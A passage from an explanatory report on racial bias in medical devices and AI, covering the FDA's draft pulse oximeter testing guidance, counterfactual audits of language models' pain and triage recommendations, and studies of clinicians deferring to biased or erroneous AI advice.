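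The FDA first responded to Sjoding's study in February 2021, when it warned patients and clinicians that skin pigmentation could affect readings, as could poor circulation, cold skin, tobacco use and nail polish. In November 2022 it convened a panel of experts, who agreed that oximeters performed differently on dark skin and that this put patients at risk. They also thought that poor circulation explained some of the difference, and asked for a standard way to assess skin pigmentation and a stricter limit on overall error. After a discussion paper in 2023 and a second panel in February 2024, the agency published draft guidance on 7 January 2025.

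### The 2025 draft and its critics

The draft recommends tests on at least 150 healthy volunteers, with 3,000 or more oximeter readings, each paired with an arterial blood sample. To assess skin tone, researchers would match each volunteer's forehead to the Monk scale, a chart of ten skin tones, and use an instrument to calculate the individual typology angle, a number that falls as skin gets darker. At least a quarter of the volunteers would have to come from each of three bands of the Monk scale. The volunteers would also have to be different people from those the manufacturer used to fit the calibration curve, because testing on the same people could make the oximeter seem more accurate than it is.

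To pass, the oximeter would still need an overall error below 3 points. The difference in average error between skin tones would also have to be below 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and below 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The manufacturer would have to show each of these with statistical confidence, so an oximeter whose measured gap was just under the limit would fail.

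This is a real improvement, because the test measures the bias directly for the first time. The limits are generous, though. Martin and colleagues point out that 1.5 points is at the upper end of what they found in EXAKT, where gaps of that size led to large differences in missed cases. Their criticism is right about most of the models they tested, but it may be too harsh on the draft in the case of the worst model. The draft's limit is for a difference of 100 degrees in the skin angle, and EXAKT compared patients 90 degrees apart. A gap of 1.5 points in EXAKT therefore corresponds to about 1.7 on the draft's scale and would fail. A gap of 1 point would become 1.1 and could pass, although an oximeter with that gap would still miss low oxygen more often in people with dark skin.

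Another weakness of testing healthy volunteers is that they have warm fingers and strong pulses. If poor circulation increases the error in dark skin, an oximeter could pass in the laboratory but be less accurate in intensive care. Testing only on patients would provide little data at very low saturations, since few patients have them when a blood sample is taken. The draft allows manufacturers to use data from ordinary care in some cases but does not require it.

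The FDA's oximeter guidance was still a draft in the autumn of 2026, and the agency's website labels it "not for implementation". On 1 October the FDA listed its plans for the next fiscal year, with finishing the guidance among its second-tier priorities, below documents on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even a final version would mainly affect new or modified devices, so hospitals could keep using the oximeters they already own.

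Manufacturers have moved ahead of the rules, at least in their advertising. Medtronic markets a newly cleared oximeter processor as more consistent across skin tones. Early results from a prospective trial by Masimo suggested equal performance across skin tones (Medical Economics, 2025). Philips obtained clearance for a sensor with an overall error of 1.6 points "across diverse skin tones", according to *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026). That figure is good, but overall error can hide a gap between groups, so a buyer should ask for the error in each group at low saturations. Independent tests are also worth waiting for. Leeb, Auchus and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on healthy volunteers in *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, and nine did worse in people with the darkest skin. In contrast,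 the two analyses in the 2024 review that manufacturers conducted on laboratory data found no greater bias in dark skin.

Benner and colleagues propose a more basic repair, replacing the usual light source with one that emits a single wavelength. If they are right about the cause, melanin would then cancel out, as engineers originally expected, and the oximeter would need no information about skin.

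In November 2023 Roots Community Health Center, a clinic in Oakland, California, sued companies that make and sell oximeters to stop them from selling the devices without a warning about dark skin. In Britain, an independent review of fairness in medical devices led by Margaret Whitehead, a professor of public health, concluded in March 2024 that oximeters performed worse on darker skin and called for better testing. The British regulator has less control over that testing than the FDA does, because it does not approve medical devices directly and expects but does not require manufacturers to meet the international standard. That standard, which calls for testing on ten volunteers, was under revision when EXAKT appeared.

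## Language models tested for the biases found in clinicians

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from human writing, including text by people who believed that Black patients feel less pain. Developers are building these models into tools for triage, note-taking and treatment advice. Researchers have therefore begun to test them with vignette studies like the ones that measured bias in clinicians.

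### How a counterfactual audit works

A counterfactual audit is a vignette study with a model in place of the clinician. In November 2026 Young and Matthews ran one on pain treatment:

1. They wrote a short case and fixed every word except those that identify the patient. In one case, the patient has had sudden flank pain for three hours, is pacing and grimacing, and has blood in the urine.
2. They filled the gap with one of eight identities (four races and two sexes), either stated, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", or implied by a name such as Lakisha Washington.
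3. They asked the model to rate the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and choose a class of painkiller.
4. They repeated each version several times, because a language model chooses its words partly at random.
5. They subtracted the answers for a white man from the answers for each other identity on the same case.

In a trial run, the cases also included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models copied that number every time, and the other two copied it in 83% and 61% of their answers. Young and Matthews removed the ratings because a model that copies a number makes no judgment that could be biased, and keeping them would have made the models look almost perfectly fair.

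### The noise floor

Many audits report a flip rate, which is how often a model's answer changes when the patient's identity changes. But the answer may also change when the same case is run again. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing the wording. The model's decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. This rate, called the noise floor, was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with addictive drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

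A flip rate therefore means little until an auditor knows the noise floor, and even then it is easy to misread. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

expected flip rate = average of the two patients' noise floors + (difference between their rates)²

Suppose a model recommends a strong opioid for a white patient in 80% of runs and for a Black patient in 70%. The chance that two runs for the same patient disagree is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% for the white patient and 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% for the Black patient, an average of 37%. The expected flip rate between the two patients is 37% + 1% = 38%.

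The true gap is 10 percentage points. Reporting only the 38% flip rate makes the bias look far larger. Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate leaves one percentage point, so an auditor may conclude that there is no bias. If the auditor measures the noise floor only on the Black patient, the flip rate will be below the floor.

The direction of the flips shows the gap. Out of 100 pairs of answers, about 24 will recommend the opioid only for the white patient and 14 only for the Black patient. Detecting that imbalance reliably takes about 300 cases, with one answer for each patient. Repeating a few cases many times is not a substitute, because it only shows how the model treats those cases.

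The noise floor also depends on how the model is set up. Lowering a setting called temperature makes its answers less random. At a temperature of zero, three of four models that the researchers ran on their own machines always repeated their answers, but a model hosted by a vendor did not. A model can give the same biased answer every time, so a low noise floor isn't a sign of quality.

### Several names and many comparisons

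Using one name per group causes the same problem as using one actor per part in Schulman's filmed cases, because a name can also suggest a person's age, class or region. When Young and Matthews used names, Google's Gemma 3 rated white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white men's names. Other patients' pain averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only white man's name, the audit might have reported a bias against white men. The differences are small and the researchers did not test them formally, but using a second name takes almost no extra work.

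Large audits also make so many comparisons that some will look significant by chance. At the usual 5% level, 1,386 comparisons could produce about 69 false alarms even if the models were completely unbiased. Statisticians therefore require stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. For one result among 1,386 to remain significant on its own after a standard correction, its p-value would have to be below about 0.00004.

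### The pain audit

Young and Matthews began with four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and six cases of their own. They then tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which are models with particular settings, such as whether they reason before answering. The proprietary models were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger models. The open-weight models included versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss, as well as Beam, which Reflection AI released in October 2026.

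Most of the evidence comes from Q-Pain, a public set of cases written by a clinician. The researchers used 50 of them, each with questions about whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high. Seventeen of the configurations answered these questions.

Of the 1,386 comparisons between a white man and another patient, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six remained significant under a milder correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

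The models differed far more from one another. The table shows selected results on the Q-Pain cases when the prompt stated the patient's race and sex. The last column gives the largest difference in how often the model offered an opioid to the white man and to any other patient.

| Configuration | Opioid offered to white man | High dose for white man | Largest difference in offers |
|---|---|---|---|
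| Gemma 3 12B, local copy | 74% | 6% | 0 points |
| Gemma 3 12B, hosted copy | 76% | 31% | 0 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, no reasoning | 97% | 11% | 1 point |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning | 84% | 8% | 10 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97% | 26% | 2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 33% | 2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 50% | 1 point |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 93% | 1 point |

The same white man would therefore receive the high dose in 6% of answers from one model and 93% from another. Even two copies of Gemma 3 differed by 25 percentage points. One was compressed and ran on the researchers' computer, while the other was fuller and ran on a vendor's. They also used different software and prompt templates, so nobody can tell which difference caused the gap. A hospital can't rely on an audit of one configuration if it installs another.

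These differences show that a hospital's choice of model can change pain treatment by much more than the racial differences the audit tested for. They don't show which model is better, because the clinician's reference answer was a low dose in all 50 cases, and a higher dose may suit some of those patients.

### What the audit could have missed

The audit gives good evidence that these models rated pain about equally. On the Q-Pain cases, it could rule out a difference of more than about a quarter of a point for every patient. That limit is half the gap Hoffman's team found among trainees with many false beliefs about race.

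The evidence on opioids is much weaker. The first part of the study had only six cases, too few to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. On the Q-Pain cases, the researchers made 238 comparisons each for opioid offers and high doses, and could not rule out a gap of 5 points in 68 of the comparisons for offers and 120 of those for high doses. Five points is roughly the gap among clinicians implied by the milder of the two pooled estimates from American treatment records, so the audit could have missed a bias of that size in the models.

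Many of the models also had little room to show a bias. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, and a model that offers opioids to nearly everyone can hardly favour him. The reference answer was always to offer an opioid, so the cases couldn't show whether a model refuses Black patients more readily when refusal is reasonable, which is probably when clinicians' doubts about a patient matter most.

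Young and Matthews did not preregister their hypotheses and describe the study as exploratory. They also acknowledge that detecting no difference in their opioid results does not prove equal treatment.

### Emergency cases with social labels

A study published in Nature Medicine in April 2025 seems to contradict the pain audit. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or a mental health evaluation more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health evaluations six to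 seven times as often as the cases called for. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled as having high incomes. These differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The models recommended more care for Black patients, which does not match the usual human pattern in pain treatment. More care can do harm when it includes an unnecessary invasive procedure or psychiatric referral. The difference in scans by income is closer to a familiar inequality, in which richer patients get more tests.

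Omar's team also ran 100 of the cases five times and found no significant differences between the repetitions. As Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, overall percentages can stay the same while many individual answers change, so this check does not show how often individual answers change when the same case is rerun. That is not a serious problem here, because the main findings compare only overall percentages.

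### Stigmatizing notes

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 passages with language that doubts, blames or disparages the patient. For example, the patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral sickle cell note is "insisting" that his pain is 10/10 in the other version.

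The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5.0. Each model chose among four treatment options, scored from 0 for the least intensive to 100 for the most intensive. All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence changed the results significantly, and the effect grew as the researchers added more. Expressions of doubt affected treatment most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, a pain condition that has no objective test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since the study.

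The patient's race, sex, age and name had far smaller effects than the language of the note. The sickle cell patients were all Black, so that case can't show an effect of race. Letting the models reason longer reduced the effect of the language but did not remove it. Asking a model to rewrite the note in neutral terms before deciding worked less well.

Some of the edits changed the facts as well as the tone. The neutral sickle cell patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", while the other version "frequently overuses" it and has sworn at a nurse. A cautious doctor might reasonably treat frequent overuse differently from occasional extra doses. More intensive care is also not always better, because the highest-scoring options include a large dose of a powerful opioid and a surgical referral for knee pain. The study shows that the models respond to this kind of language,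 but part of the response could be defensible.

A model that responds to the wording of patients' notes can create a racial disparity even if it ignores race. Suppose a sentence doubting the patient lowers the chance of getting a strong painkiller from 60% to 40%, and clinicians put such a sentence in 15% of Black patients' notes and 5% of white patients' notes. On average, Black patients then have a 57% chance of getting the drug and white patients have a 59% chance. Changing only the race in a note would not change the model's output, so an ordinary counterfactual audit would find no bias.

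### Why the results differ

Newer models may have less racial bias in pain treatment. Young and Matthews cite an audit with the Q-Pain cases in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender. A later study, by a different Young, gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real cases and found that race and sex had no effect on pain ratings or opioid recommendations. The change may come from training models to respond carefully when a patient's race is stated, though nobody has tested this directly. Omar's models must date from early 2025 or before, which could account for some of the racial differences in that study. But Huang's models are newer than several in the pain audit, and they still respond to stigmatizing notes.

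The effect also depends on the cue. Young and Matthews describe a triage study in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. This fits the two studies that found large effects, since Omar's labels included homelessness and Huang's notes mentioned drug use and missed appointments. The pain audit used none of these cues.

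Tasks differ in how much they leave to the model's judgment. In the first part of the pain audit, the clinical case explained 86% to 100% of the variation in pain ratings, so the patient's identity could only have had a small influence. Triage and mental health referral leave more to judgment. An earlier triage audit by Young and Matthews found that changing the patient's gender altered 9.9% to 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. The lower figures are within the range of noise floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured on other models, so they could be mostly noise.

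Models can also differ on the same task. Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, changed the patient's race in ten emergency cases and checked where the most important diagnoses appeared in each model's list. They found no significant differences for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3, two for Gemini 2.5 Pro, four for Llama 3.3 and eight for Grok 3. Chance could easily explain two differences, but it is a less likely explanation for eight. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication, whereas the pain audit found no consistent difference between the sexes in its ratings.

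Sample size explains some of the remaining disagreement. If each of the nine models in Omar's study answered every version once, each patient background had about 9,000 answers to a given question. That is enough to detect a difference of about 2 percentage points, which the pain audit would usually have missed. Sample size doesn't explain a sixfold difference in mental health referrals, but the pain audit didn't cover those referrals or include LGBTQIA+ patients.

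The studies are therefore more consistent than their headlines suggest. In short, clear cases, recent models show little sign of undertreating pain just because the patient is described as Black. There is much less reason to be confident that they are unbiased when cases include social labels, use real clinical notes or involve close decisions.

### What the models were compared with

None of these audits can show whether a model is more or less biased than a clinician. Young and Matthews compared their results with published disparities in human care, not with clinicians who judged the same cases. Omar's team used a baseline derived from physicians. It shows what care a case calls for, but not how much a label would have changed the physicians' decisions. The expert lists that Xing and Gouliev used have the same limitation.

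Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which stigmatizing notes made physicians treat patients less aggressively. They conclude that models "inherit and exacerbate" this human bias. It is plausible that models inherit the bias, but showing that they exacerbate it would require evidence that they changed their decisions more than physicians did, and the study did not give its notes to physicians.

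Three studies did give models and clinicians the same questions. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* (Kim, Cai and colleagues, 2023) entered 19 published vignettes into ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and Google's Bard and compared their answers with those of clinicians in the original studies. In one vignette, 52% of clinicians recommended a clot-dissolving drug for a Black man and 48% for a white man, while one chatbot recommended it only for a white man.

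The researchers kept only that chatbot's first answer for each patient, which isn't comparable to a percentage from 220 clinicians. Its apparently much greater bias could be due to chance. If it would recommend the drug half the time for either man, one answer for each would recommend it only for the white man in one test out of four. Both chatbots are also long out of date.

Deb and Rodman came closer to a proper comparison in March 2024, when they gave GPT-4 and Gemini Pro the two pain cases and the statements about race that Hoffman's 222 trainees had judged. Neither the models' nor the trainees' pain ratings differed significantly by race. Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the false statements, the trainees 12% and GPT-4 9%. Across all raters combined, those that accepted more false statements were less likely to give a Black patient a high pain rating.

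Deb and Rodman found no difference between models and trainees in how false beliefs related to pain ratings. For GPT-4, however, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0 to about 1,300, so the study could hardly have detected a difference. The researchers also gave the models each trainee's age, sex and year of training, so the study partly measured how well the models imitate medical students. Hoffman's cases had been public for eight years and may have been in the training data. Developers have since replaced both models.

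Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, gave seven models a 2017 survey in which 137 physicians had chosen which preventive services to discuss with two patients. The models were mostly small ones from OpenAI and Google, along with DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The patients were a white woman and a Black man who also differed in age and family history, so the study can't measure racial bias.

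The models agreed closely with the physicians where most physicians agreed, but not where physicians were divided. In short visits, 38% of physicians would probably have discussed diet, exercise or weight, compared with 9% of the models' simulated physicians. The models' answers also varied much less than the physicians' answers. A model that learned from clinicians could similarly turn a preference held by a small majority into nearly uniform practice.

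### A fair head-to-head test

A fair test would use new, unpublished cases, so the models could not have learned the answers. The cases should include close decisions and some in which withholding treatment is right. Clinicians and models would read the same full notes and answer the same questions. The notes would contain doubting and blaming language about as often as real notes do, and each note with such language would have a neutral version for comparison.

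Researchers would randomly assign each patient's identity, using several names per group and stating the patient's race in some cases. Clinicians would judge these cases mixed in with unrelated ones, under realistic time pressure. The model should have the exact settings and instructions the hospital plans to use, and should not be told to imitate a physician of a certain age.

The model and clinicians should also be compared at equal strictness, as in Kleinberg's bail study, because a model that gives the high dose to nearly everyone or almost nobody can show little racial gap. A medical study could ask the model for a probability for each patient or a ranking of patients, then compare its racial gap with the clinicians' at the same overall treatment rate.

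Comparing two gaps takes far more data than detecting one. Suppose clinicians give an opioid to 60% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. Detecting this 10-point gap takes about 380 independent decisions per group. Showing that it is larger than a model's 5-point gap takes about 1,540 per group, even if the model's gap is known exactly. If the model recommends the opioid for 80% of white patients and answers once for each patient, detecting its 5-point gap would take about 1,100 cases. Asking the model about each patient several times would reduce that number by averaging out the noise. Before collecting any data, researchers should decide how small a difference would count as equal treatment and set that margin well below the human gap.

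Recruiting clinicians would account for nearly all the expense, since the paid model responses in the pain audit cost $14.68. A hospital that kept its cases private could reuse the clinicians' answers and retest only the model whenever the vendor changed it.

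## What happens when clinicians decide with an algorithm

Clinicians who overrule an algorithm more often for one group can widen the gap between groups, as in the earlier example of algorithm A. This can happen even when the algorithm is unbiased.

Suppose 100 patients in each of groups X and Y need a certain treatment. Clinicians working alone identify 70 of these patients in X and 80 in Y. The hospital then buys a score that flags 80 of them in each group, so by this measure the score is unbiased. Clinicians act on 95% of these flags in group Y but only 80% in group X, perhaps because they are quicker to doubt that group's symptoms. In both groups, they also find half of the patients the score missed.

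| Patients who need treatment | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the score | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged, and the clinician acts | 64 | 76 |
| Not flagged, but the clinician finds them | 10 | 10 |
| Total found with the score | 74 | 86 |
| Total found without the score | 70 | 80 |

The gap grows from 10 patients to 12 even though the score works equally well for both groups, so an audit of the score alone would find no problem.

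Clinicians can override a score more often in one group without being biased. In Paulus and Kent's example, a positive result meant a 50% chance of illness in one group and 63% in the other. A clinician who overrode only the false alarms, and all of them, would override 50% of the alerts in the first group and 37% in the second. A fair comparison is therefore between patients who turn out to need the treatment, as in the table.

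*Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) proposes designing algorithms that cannot make decisions less fair, whichever parts of the advice people accept. In the example, a tool could flag up to ten patients in group X whom clinicians would otherwise miss, and nobody extra in group Y. Every flag a clinician accepted would narrow the gap. The researchers tested their method on the decisions of 170 judges and found that it produced much fairer results than a conventionally fair algorithm. But this tool would not find the patients clinicians miss in group Y, which is hard to defend if the hospital could treat everyone.

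### Evidence of selective overriding

Some of the clearest evidence comes from criminal sentencing. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study of judges who received algorithmic advice. A defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted whether the judge departed from the advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones. The judges may have known relevant facts that the algorithm did not use, so the pattern suggests bias without proving it. The review also cites a survey of 21 articles that found little evidence that effects differed by race or ethnicity, and few high-quality studies.

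Richardson, McGinn and Jones (2019) found that providers in a large randomized trial used a decision tool more often with Black patients. The tool was designed to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for coughs and colds. White patients already received more antibiotics, so using the tool more often with Black patients could widen the difference in prescribing. It is less clear which group would be worse off, because antibiotics don't help against viruses and can have side effects. White patients may have been the ones who missed out on better care.

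Groups can also differ in which alerts they trigger. If clinicians ignore one kind of alert for all patients, and one group triggers it more often, overall override rates will differ between groups even though clinicians treat them the same way. Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, designed their analysis of a New York health system to separate these two explanations.

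How much a tool leaves to the clinician seems to matter. *Mitigation of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Chlamydia and Gonorrhea Testing* describes software that prompted clinicians to test for the two infections. Before the software, Black patients had 2.1 times white patients' odds of getting a test. When the clinics used the software for targeted testing, the odds ratio was still 2.09. When they used it to offer testing universally, patients of all groups for whom it gave an alert got tests at similar rates. A plausible reason is that an offer to everyone leaves less room for a clinician's guess about who is at risk. (Equal testing is only a fair result if the groups have similar needs.)

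### GPT-4's advice on chest pain

The chest pain trial by Goh and colleagues, which supplied part of the human baseline earlier, also tested whether doctors respond differently to the same advice depending on the patient. Fifty physicians each answered four questions about a filmed patient, who was either a white man or a Black woman. After answering each of the first two questions, they read a response that GPT-4 had produced in advance and could change their answer. For the last two, they could ask GPT-4 anything they liked.

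| Average share of correct answers | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Physicians improved by about 18 percentage points with either patient, and the two improvements did not differ significantly (p = 0.88). The advice neither worsened nor substantially reduced the existing racial gap.

The trial was too small to show that physicians take advice equally for both patients. If individual physicians' improvements had a standard deviation of one question out of four, a trial with 25 physicians per group could not rule out a difference of about 14 percentage points, which is most of the total improvement. The trial also used only one case, and the initial gap favoured the Black woman, so it provides little evidence about physicians who start with the more familiar bias in the opposite direction.

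GPT-4 also had an advantage because it received a written summary that described the subtle abnormality in the patient's heart tracing, while the physicians had to spot it themselves. The responses dated from 2023, and when the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, a newer version sometimes gave the wrong answer to the first question. The trial is useful mainly as a design that a hospital could repeat with a current model, more cases and many more physicians.

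### When the advice is wrong

A biased tool would do little harm if clinicians noticed its mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they do in 2022 and early 2023, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, each participant judged whether each of nine patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Two cases came without AI predictions, six came with them, and one came with the opinion of an imaginary colleague.

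Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw an explanation of each prediction, a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. For a biased model, the map might highlight areas of low bone density, which is common in old age but irrelevant to pneumonia.

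| AI prediction | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Participants diagnosed patients correctly 73% of the time without AI. Biased models lowered their accuracy several times as much as standard models raised it. Most of the loss came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. With the age-biased model, those harmed would probably be older patients treated for pneumonia they didn't have. Explanations barely helped, even though the researchers had meant the models' faults to be obvious. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* quotes Jabbour as saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

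People tend to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

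Clinicians can still be misled by an algorithm's errors after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 14 points lower than the other half after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

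If the other three cases were unaffected, physicians lost about 28 points on each case with flawed advice. If the same loss occurred in practice, and a model gave bad advice for 20% of Black patients and 10% of white patients, the errors would lower doctors' average scores by 5.6 points for Black patients and 2.8 for white patients. The doctors would pass on part of the model's bias even if they had none of their own.

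A June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

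The traffic light helps with errors that other models can detect, but it would probably help less with a bias that models share. All nine models in the study of stigmatizing notes recommended less intensive care when a note cast doubt on the patient, so a light based on three such models could easily show green despite this bias.

Clinicians do sometimes correct poor advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested an AI system whose recommendations were better overall than the treatment 6,928 sepsis patients had received, but much worse in complex cases. They gave six complex decisions to 228 American critical care physicians. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the system. (Doing better than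 blind obedience doesn't show that the advice helped.)

The sepsis physicians may have done better because they were specialists making the kind of decision they make at work. Racial bias is probably also harder to catch than a bad sepsis recommendation. A slightly low risk score or a slightly small dose looks reasonable for any one patient, and the pattern appears only across many patients. The doctors who enrolled patients in the care-management programme could have corrected for a biased score, but they made only about a tenth of the possible correction.

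### Diagnosing skin disease on light and dark skin

A tool that works equally well for two groups can still widen the gap between them. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of 46 skin diseases to physicians in 39 countries, including 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians. Participants typed up to three diagnoses. If an AI system suggested a different one, they could add it to their list, make it their leading diagnosis or ignore it.

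Without AI help, dermatologists included the right disease among their three diagnoses for 38% of images, and primary care physicians did so for 19%. Both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on images of dark skin. The AI system was right 47% of the time, and its accuracy was very similar across skin tones. On the eight main diseases, its suggestions raised the share of correct leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary care physicians.

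But the suggestions widened the primary care physicians' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by 5 points. The physicians became more accurate on both, but they improved only about half as much on dark skin as on light skin. The study found no significant widening among dermatologists.

A little algebra shows why this is surprising. Suppose clinicians never abandon a correct diagnosis. Then:

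accuracy with the tool = h + (1 − h) × T × r

Here h is the share of cases clinicians get right alone, T is how often the tool is right in the cases they get wrong, and r is how often they accept those correct suggestions. If T and r are the same for both skin tones, the accuracy gap can only shrink, because clinicians make more errors on dark skin, which gives the tool more to correct. For example, let h be 15% for light skin and 11% for dark skin, with T and r both at 50%. Accuracy rises to 36% and 33%, and the gap falls from 4 points to 3. If clinicians accept only 40% of the correct suggestions on dark skin, accuracy on dark skin rises only to 29%, and the gap grows to more than 7 points.

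So either the physicians used the suggestions less well on dark skin, or the system was right less often in the dark-skin cases where they needed it. Groh and colleagues favour the first explanation, since generalists may not know which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. This explanation fits their finding that primary care physicians who mostly saw white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light. We cannot tell which explanation is right from a tool's overall accuracy, because T depends on which cases the clinicians get wrong.

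The screen layout also affected accuracy. When the button for making the algorithm's suggestion the leading diagnosis came last instead of first, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were 12 percentage points less accurate, and primary care physicians' were 7 percentage points less accurate. Results from evaluating the software with one layout may therefore not apply to another.

A newer experiment reached a different result. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which later appeared in Nature Medicine, Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 153 primary care physicians with an AI system that was right about 79% of the time. Its advice raised the share of correct leading diagnoses from 11.5% to about 33%, and the gap between skin tones fell from 4.6 percentage points to 2.9.

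Xu and colleagues describe this as a reduction in disparities, but neither gap was statistically significant, and the interval for the second runs from −1.8 to 7.6 points. The relative change is more impressive. If these figures apply to equal numbers of light-skin and dark-skin images, physicians' accuracy on dark skin rose from about two thirds of their accuracy on light skin to about nine tenths.

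They think the tool's accuracy explains the difference between the two studies. The earlier experiment also had an artificially improved version of its system, which was right 84% of the time, and they say that version reduced the gap. This makes sense, since a better tool has a higher T and clinicians probably trust it more. The result is encouraging for current AI models, which are much better than those of 2024, but higher average accuracy doesn't guarantee a high T in every group.

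The primary care physicians in the newer study also lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong, which seems to contradict the trials of automation bias. The main reason may be their low accuracy without AI. They were right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice would rarely have replaced a correct answer.

Many designers suggest asking clinicians for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's. In the same study, showing the AI's diagnosis first made physicians more likely to defer to it, although their final accuracy was about the same. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, also found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders (85% with the AI first and 82% with the clinician first). Asking clinicians first also gives a hospital a record of what they would have decided alone.

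### What an evaluation should report

A hospital that wants to know whether a tool makes care fairer should measure each group's outcomes with and without the tool, then calculate:

change in the gap = (Y with the tool − X with the tool) − (Y without the tool − X without the tool)

For the score at the start of this section, the gap is (86 − 74) − (80 − 70) = 2 points wider. The hospital should also report the change for each group, which here is 4 more patients in X and 6 more in Y. Override rates and audits of the tool alone help explain the result but can't replace it.

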